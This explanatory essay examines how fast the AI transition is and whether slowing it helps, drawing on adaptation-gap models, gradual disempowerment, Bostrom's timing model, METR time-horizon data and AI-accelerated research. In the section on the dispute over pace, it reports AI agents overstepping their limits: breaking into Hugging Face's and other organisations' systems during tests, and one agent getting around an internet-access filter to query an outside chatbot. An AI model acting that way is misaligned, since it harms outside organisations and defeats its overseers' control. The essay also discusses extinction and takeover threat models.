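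In the gap model, if conditions change ten times faster and people adapt 5.3 times faster, people settle 1.9 times as far behind as before. Those who were less than halfway to their limit could still cope. But if both the technology and the fast part of adaptation speed up a hundredfold, people end up about 11 times as far behind, because the tenth of adaptation that doesn't speed up limits how fast they can adapt.

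The same arithmetic limits how far MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about averages applies. If half of all research fields go 19 times faster and the other half don't speed up, average progress is ten times faster. But if a process has two equally long steps that must happen in order, and only one goes 19 times faster, the whole process goes just 1.9 times faster. Overall progress can come from whichever fields speed up, but a worker who needs both a new course and a new employer has to wait for both.

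The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they don't always have to. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but Americans could not get it until December, after trials. Once the other steps are fast, a slow step like this takes up most of the time. But people can shorten slow steps too. Earlier vaccines had taken years, whereas COVID-19 vaccine companies overlapped the stages of their trials and built up manufacturing before they had the results. In the ten-year example, starting the slow one-year step at the same time as the rest would cut the total from 1.9 years to one.

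This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start slow work early, such as agreements to share power and reforms that would let officials use advanced AI. Governments can also remove some delays, as Parliament did in 1842 when it passed a mining law within three months of a shocking report.

The quickest way to remove a slow human step is to let AI make the decision. Bernardi and colleagues list this among the dangers that societies need to adapt to. Each institution might hand over decisions because AI seems faster or better, until people can no longer check what the AI systems are doing. A society could then respond to change very quickly, but people would no longer control how it responds.

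If the fixed steps are the real limit, they should take up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. In the ten-year example, the election or trial takes up 10% of the time at first and 53% after everything else speeds up. Records of how long projects spend on research, approval and construction could show this shift. If approval times shrink along with the rest, the approvals were not fixed steps.

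A slow step can also protect people if it delays the technology rather than the response to it. A new medicine has to pass through trials, regulators and hospital budgets before it comes into general use, so doctors and patients have longer to prepare for it. An election delays the response to a change that may already have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe delays to the technology, while MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about delays to the response. AI-written software that breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't have to pass through any of the steps that slow a medicine, but the hospital still needs budget approval to replace its machines.

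## Whether more time would be used, and what delay costs

A slower transition gives people more time to adapt, but they still have to use it. A hospital that gets five years' warning instead of two is no safer if it never budgets for new computers. Delay also leaves people suffering longer from problems that the new technology might have solved.

### Losing influence by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotting, but more because firms and states need people. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can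 refuse orders. As AI systems take over this work, firms and states have less reason to give people what they want. Some governments funded by oil revenue already respond less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same.

People might see AI taking over human roles and still fail to stop it, because each step benefits those who take it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to faster competitors, and a state that keeps human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the change harder to reverse. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even a sensible remedy, such as having the state share out the wealth that AI produces, can backfire, because citizens keep their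 incomes but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. GDP could grow quickly throughout, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing.

In the gap model, this means *r*, the fraction of the gap that people close each year, shrinks during the transition. If people can tolerate a gap of 20 units, a change of half a unit a year is safe while they close 5% of the gap annually, but too fast once they close less than 2.5%. A slower transition then protects people only if they use the time to preserve their ability to respond. Speed still matters in this account because Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to outpace the institutions that regulate it.

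Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail may cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before such AI exists.

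History partly supports Jedlička. British workers won reforms when most of them could not vote, and in 2026 prominent people called for slower AI development while AI still did only part of people's work. But employers and governments have always needed the people who protested. The two sides therefore disagree about whether opposition will form while people still have this leverage, and neither has a measure of how quickly people might lose it. Jedlička's argument also gives more reason to expect that people will resist than that they will succeed.

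### Acting early or acting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in preventing technology from doing harm. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Later generations knew far more about the harm, but they had already built their homes, shops and workplaces too far apart to manage easily without cars.

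Whether slower adoption helps depends on whether the harm takes time to identify or appears only after widespread use. Suppose a technology becomes too entrenched to change once half the population uses it. That takes five years if 10% of the population adopts it each year, and 25 years if 2% does. Researchers who need ten years to identify the harm would finish in time only if adoption were slower. But if the harm appears only after 60% of people use the technology, they would discover it too late at either speed. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are flexible and cheap to correct, which helps with both kinds of harm.

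People have known about the harm from climate change for decades and still responded slowly. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts while most of the benefit goes to others, and companies and workers who depend on fossil fuels have good reason to resist.

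Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Countries agreed to cut production in 1987, 13 years later. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The comparison suggests that the cost of the alternatives and the strength of the opposition matter more than the length of the warning. Still, governments did use some of the extra decades on climate. By subsidising solar power while it was expensive, they helped make it about 85% cheaper between 2010 and 2019.

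### The economics of slowing down

Workers have a more direct use for extra time, because they can move to other jobs before their old ones disappear. But economists have a strong argument against deliberately slowing a useful change. If markets work well and the people who make decisions bear all the costs of adjustment, a government does best to let the change happen at once and let everyone adjust at their own pace. Anyone who argues for slowing the change therefore has to show where these conditions fail.

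In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2022) are concerned with the unequal losses that arise when people take time to change jobs. A sudden shock cuts the pay of everyone in an affected occupation, while a gradual one does most of its damage after many workers have left. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend temporary taxes on the new technology or on imports.

Suppose pay in an occupation falls by 30%, and a tenth of the remaining workers leave each year for jobs at the old pay. If the fall is sudden, the average worker loses three years' pay. If pay falls evenly over ten years, the average loss is about 1.9 years' pay. But workers may have less reason to leave when pay falls gradually. If only 6% leave each year during those ten years, the average loss is about 2.7 years' pay, and most of the benefit disappears. Lehr and Restrepo allow for this response in their formulas, along with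 existing income taxes and assistance programmes. They apply the formulas to competition from Chinese imports and the automation of routine jobs, and also conclude that Colombia should have opened its economy to trade more gradually in 1990.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) gives a reason to slow automation even if a government does not care about inequality. In its model, displaced workers find new work slowly and can't borrow enough to cover the wait. For example, a change might cost a worker $10,000 this year and return $12,000 in higher pay three years later. At 5% interest, the later sum is worth about $10,400 today, so the change looks worthwhile. But if the worker's income has temporarily fallen from $36,000 to $20,000, an extra dollar now may be worth 1.8 times as much to them as one after recovery. The $12,000 is then worth only about $6,700 to the worker today.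 Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too quickly.

Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate considerably faster than is best, and that slowing automation to the optimal speed raises welfare by 4%. Slowing it still brings important gains when the government provides generous social insurance. Their argument assumes that the government can tax automation but can't fully solve workers' difficulty borrowing in other ways. It supports a slowdown only while workers are moving to new jobs and short of money, not permanently.

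How long a slowdown needs to last therefore depends on how quickly workers change occupations. If workers leave the occupation only by retiring, and are spread evenly across 48-year careers, a sudden 30% pay cut costs the average worker 7.2 years' pay. Spreading the cut over ten years reduces the loss to about 5.8 years' pay, a much smaller proportional reduction than for workers who change jobs. If AI eventually does nearly all work better than people, workers will have nowhere to move to even with extra time, though they could still use that time to save money or campaign for a share of the profits.

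### Whether speed changes the outcome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, they add that this would happen whether AI improved quickly or slowly. Their argument depends only on AI systems continuing to get better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

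They think the danger comes from the level AI reaches, as with an ordinary tipping point, rather than from how fast it gets there. Time still matters, because they want countries to ban advanced AI, and a ban would take time to negotiate and enforce. But if they are right, slower progress saves lives only if people use the extra time to stop or to find a much safer method. Their claim is only as strong as the prediction that safety research will fail. If researchers can make AI safe given another ten years, the speed of progress may determine the outcome.

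Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon, because someone who waits until the danger is obvious may have very little time left. In their view, small steps could take AI across a threshold like the one between apes and humans, and nobody knows how far away that threshold is. They compare the situation to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. When the bacteria cover a thousandth of the dish, they need only about ten more hours to fill it.

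In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that the final period may be short but thinks it is the most useful time to have. Before developers can build AGI, safety researchers must study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Afterwards, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

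In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. A 20% chance that the system kills everyone would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after another year and 8% after five more. The first few months are by far the most valuable in this scenario only because Bostrom assumed these rates, which nobody has measured.

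To use this period, developers also have to recognise when it has begun and be able to stop. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart, so one that paused alone would soon lose its lead. He expects safety tests to be better at exposing terrible systems than at telling fairly safe ones apart. In his model, a system with a 10% risk passes a test 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is only weak evidence of which system was tested.

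Late in development, a pause of a few months is useful to researchers who are ready to test a system, but it is too short for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law or a worker who needs four years to retrain. Legislatures and workers need time earlier, when it is harder to know what to prepare for.

### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

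In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

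The choice is different if people can wait for safety to improve. In Bostrom's timing model, the delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is now the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

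| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If a launch has a 20% risk of failure and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. But people also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 80% chance of success, which lowers their chance of benefiting by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so a long wait is not worthwhile, and the delay in the model is only eight months.

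The best delay also differs between people. Under the same formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer earlier dates, and that giving their interests extra weight strengthens the case for launching sooner.

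Some results are very sensitive to the assumptions. In the simple model, launching at once is best if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. His reading has some basis. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he finds that letting the decision-maker choose how quickly to develop AGI, as well as how long to pause, often makes the best launch date earlier.

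Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. Development could move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively afterwards. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept a later one. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and they are stronger objections to badly designed pauses than to pausing in general.

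### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the life expectancy and well-being of people now alive, a choice many critics reject. Kulveit objects in the comments that ordinary people also want happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse this narrow view as a complete ethics, but that examining one part of a complicated question can still be useful. He adds that people should want a later launch if they care about their children and an earlier one if they care about their parents.

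Commenters also disagree about how much people care about more distant generations. One points out that emissions keep rising despite decades of debate about the climate, while another replies that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. A little concern is enough to allow a much longer delay. A third commenter suggests assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula for life expectancy then allows a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

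Another objection is that the model treats death as the worst outcome. AI could instead leave most people under the permanent control of a few, who might treat them cruelly. Including such outcomes in the model makes a risky launch less attractive, and favours waiting if safety work also makes those outcomes less likely.

Some commenters call the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years after a successful launch arbitrary. In the basic timing model, raising it changes the best delay only slightly. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth a year, even an unlimited lifespan shortens the delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, so one commenter is wrong to claim that a figure of a million years would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. A much lower figure matters more. Cutting it to 100 years raises the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to more than five years.

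Medicine could also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom includes scenarios in which death rates fall sharply before launch, but critics complain that he never estimates how likely this is. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would justify a longer wait. He doubts that cryonics will help many people, because so few have chosen it, and notes that progress against ageing has been slow. If weaker AI can speed up that progress, people could get some of the medical benefits without taking the larger risk of superintelligence, and they would lose less by waiting.

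## How fast the AI transition is by each measure

The length of programming tasks that AI can do has been growing about eightfold a year on the best-known test. Yet fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI, and world output is growing at close to its usual rate. The AI transition therefore looks extremely fast when judged by what the systems can do, but typical of a new technology when judged by production and jobs.

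### How quickly abilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns the results into one number. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs:

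chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

METR (2026) published three estimates of the doubling time in January, each based on a different stretch of the record:

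| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than January's 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, both from mid-2026, give about four months, the basis for the eightfold yearly growth figure.

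These estimates became less reliable as the models improved. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 6 hours, so the range allows for anything from no progress in those two months to more than three doublings. In May METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

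Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. This may explain part of the fast growth in those years. But it also means that if models kept doubling their horizons afterwards, they were improving faster than before on the underlying scale of difficulty.

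The research institute Epoch AI instead measures ability by combining scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from an internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers the rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. This fits the four-month estimates but is only a weak check on them, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

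### Tests and real work

Tests favour work that a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks involve no other people and rarely penalise mistakes, and that METR compared the models with a small and unrepresentative group of humans. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Under METR's formula, if *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only four hours at 80% and less than ten minutes at 99%. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

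METR has tried to meet some of these objections. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results from new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

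Companies have also begun to publish how their own AI agents perform in daily research. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents finish it without human help. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the latest figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
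| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure. If the real horizon also doubled every four months, it would reach the current test-based estimates in five doublings, or about 20 months. But Naam finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October.

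The success rates in the table suggest that the measured speed of progress depends on how much reliability one demands. Fitting METR's curve to each month, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. This is a rough calculation from two points a month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points. Still, they are close to Naam's estimate of 16 minutes. Agents seem to have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but their reliability on short tasks has improved only slightly. The 80% horizon matters more to a firm deciding whether it still needs someone to check the work.

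The in-house figures could also understate progress, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. Outside the AI companies, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

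### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

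METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports its best guess that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and using AI raises that to twice the old pace.

Employees with access to the most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on part of the work doubles the overall pace if the rest, about 45%, still runs at its old speed. The self-reports may also be too high. If they are about right, the slow work limits how much more Anthropic can gain from faster assistants, unless AI learns to do that work too.

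A doubled pace does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each generation of AI cuts the work of building the next by 20%, but each generation is also 25% harder to build than the last. Then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so every generation takes as long as the one before. If each is only 10% harder, the time shrinks by 12% a generation and progress keeps accelerating. The dispute is over which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured both numbers well.

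In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues presented evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier experiment that also suggested AI models were still weak researchers. It used a competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% they cut from the training time. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, enough to pay for a cut of about 4% at that price. The two best models cut the time by 1% and 1.5%. Both are older than the internal models that METR later found were speeding up work at Anthropic, so the experiment is weak evidence about late 2026.

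The finding about Anthropic has other possible explanations. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration through increased spending. Evidence on AI progress in general is also mixed. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, mainly in programming and mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

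Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

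### Firms, output and jobs

AI adoption is growing much more slowly than AI ability. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Over the same eight months, a time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled.

Baumann's rule measures a transition by how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. If AI adoption follows an S-curve at the Census pace, that would take about 12 years, and the share of firms using AI would reach 90% around 2035. Electric motors took roughly two decades to go from 5% to half of the power in American factories, while AI would go from 5% to half of firms in about eight years. By this comparison, AI is spreading two or three times as fast as electricity did. However, these projections extrapolate from only eight months of data. The survey also counts a firm as a user however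 little it relies on AI, so adoption could reach 90% long before firms have reorganised their work.

The transition hardly shows up in economic time. World output has grown by about 3% a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to the International Monetary Fund. Four years of that growth equal 3.4 years of economic time, because Baumann assumes 3.5% growth in an ordinary year. AI has not yet made the world economy grow faster, though it may be changing how people live and produce. The critics of GDP would expect steady growth even before a very rapid takeoff, so it is poor evidence that one isn't coming.

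The best evidence on jobs comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study American payroll records. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their first study a year earlier. They find no comparable loss across the workforce.

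If the gap opened steadily after ChatGPT appeared, it grew by nearly 6% a year. British handloom weaving lost about 4% of its workers a year after 1830, though that figure covers weavers of all ages. The AI case differs in who is hurt most. When telephone exchanges became automatic, women starting work found other jobs and the older operators suffered most, whereas employers now seem to be keeping experienced workers and hiring fewer beginners. This is gentler, because fewer people lose a job they already have, but it makes it harder to adjust as earlier workforces did, through new workers finding other jobs. One would expect this pattern if AI does junior tasks first, as Asriyan and colleagues fear.

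AI may not be the main cause. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both would hit young programmers hard. In their first study, the researchers compared more and less exposed workers in the same firm at the same time, which rules out anything that affects a whole firm equally, but not a general habit of cutting junior office jobs first when money is tight. If interest rates caused the gap, it should close as borrowing gets cheaper, whereas if AI did, it should keep growing and spread to older workers as the systems improve.

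### Adaptation over the same months

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The first of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were late.

If AI time horizons double every four months, a 16-month legislative delay covers four doublings, so AI will be able to do tasks 16 times as long when the duties begin as when they were first due. An AI that could manage a 16-hour task in August 2026 would manage a 256-hour task, more than six working weeks, by December 2027. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the increase is less than sixfold, and with a doubling time of 89 days it is about 44-fold.

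A sixteenfold rise in task length doesn't put the law sixteen times as far behind, because task length doesn't measure harm. The law's duties concern how a firm tests, documents and supervises a system, and many would apply equally well to a stronger one. The rise matters most for rules that assume a person can check the system's work, because checking gets harder as tasks get longer.

The people who measure AI also need time to adapt. METR acknowledged in January that its test set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and it published results from a harder set in November. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown more than fivefold in between.

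Anthropic's safety rules set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A safety plan tied to a level of ability gives no warning time if the company recognises that level only after passing it.

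### The dispute over pace

AI companies slowed down in 2026 more because of accidents than because of forecasts. During a cybersecurity test in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In September, another agent got around a filter on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

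Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses were short compared with the trend's doubling time. Two weeks is about an eighth of that time, so a complete two-week stop would leave time horizons about 8% shorter than they would otherwise be. By November, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

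The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than this. Amodei wanted "an extra year or two" for safety work to catch up, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call. A company that halves its pace must hold it there for two years to gain one extra year, and for four years to gain two. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would only return the company to its speed of 2024 and 2025.

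President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also rejected a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that a general slowdown is unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He holds that each company can stop when it finds a problem. That works for faults that show up in tests, but it is less helpful to legislatures and workers, who would need the whole industry to slow down for much longer than it takes to fix one model.

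### How long the rest may take

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predictions earlier. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and Christiano, who sees a reasonable chance that AI will cause a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows a government. The magazine calls such near dates outliers even among people who worry about AI.

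A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can still begin soon and end quickly, so his warning is consistent with his position as the best-known defender of a slow takeoff.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if it were not at least close by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

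The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In a survey from April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does come by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and that of the institute's most accurate forecasters is 2047. These dates are later partly because the panel's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, whereas the 2027 forecasts concern AI research alone. The panel also answered before METR's report, and the institute has said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress on tests. That is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but not necessarily to 2027, since the gap between tests and real work remains.

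People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how fast technology will advance afterwards. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR asks how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, each calendar year would bring once AI can do all of scientists' thinking. On one view, AI first improves itself for a few months while little changes outside the data centres, then produces centuries' worth of technology within weeks or months. On another, progress takes off only after AI has also automated factories and mines, so the change is spread over several years. Many sceptics expect only a modest speed-up. Cotra's case for slowing AI depends on one of the faster views being right, because having a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives would help little if neither is coming soon.

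The table below compares the forecasts with the two earlier transitions. It counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to 2028 for the short forecasts and to 2050 for the panel's median. It assumes that the world economy keeps growing by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 20 years.

| Clock | Farming | Industrialisation | AI by 2028 | AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 3,000 | 173 | 6 | 28 |
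| Generations | about 112 | about 6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Economic years | at most 70 | about 60 | 5 | 24 |
| Share of the previous doubling time | 1.3% | 20% | 30% | 140% |

The AI columns end when the technology is expected to be ready rather than when people have adapted to it, so they probably understate the length of the transition. If growth speeds up sharply before people have adapted, the columns will also understate the number of economic years.

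Even so, the AI transition is much faster than the farming and industrial transitions in calendar years and generations, on either forecast. On Hanson's clock it is the slowest of the three, because the industrial economy doubles quickly. To match industrialisation on that clock, the AI transition would have to finish in four years, and to match farming, in about three months. Its speed relative to past growth is therefore not unusual, even on the 2028 forecast, but it would leave unusually little time for generational replacement. About an eighth of today's workers would retire in six years, compared with more than half in 28 years.
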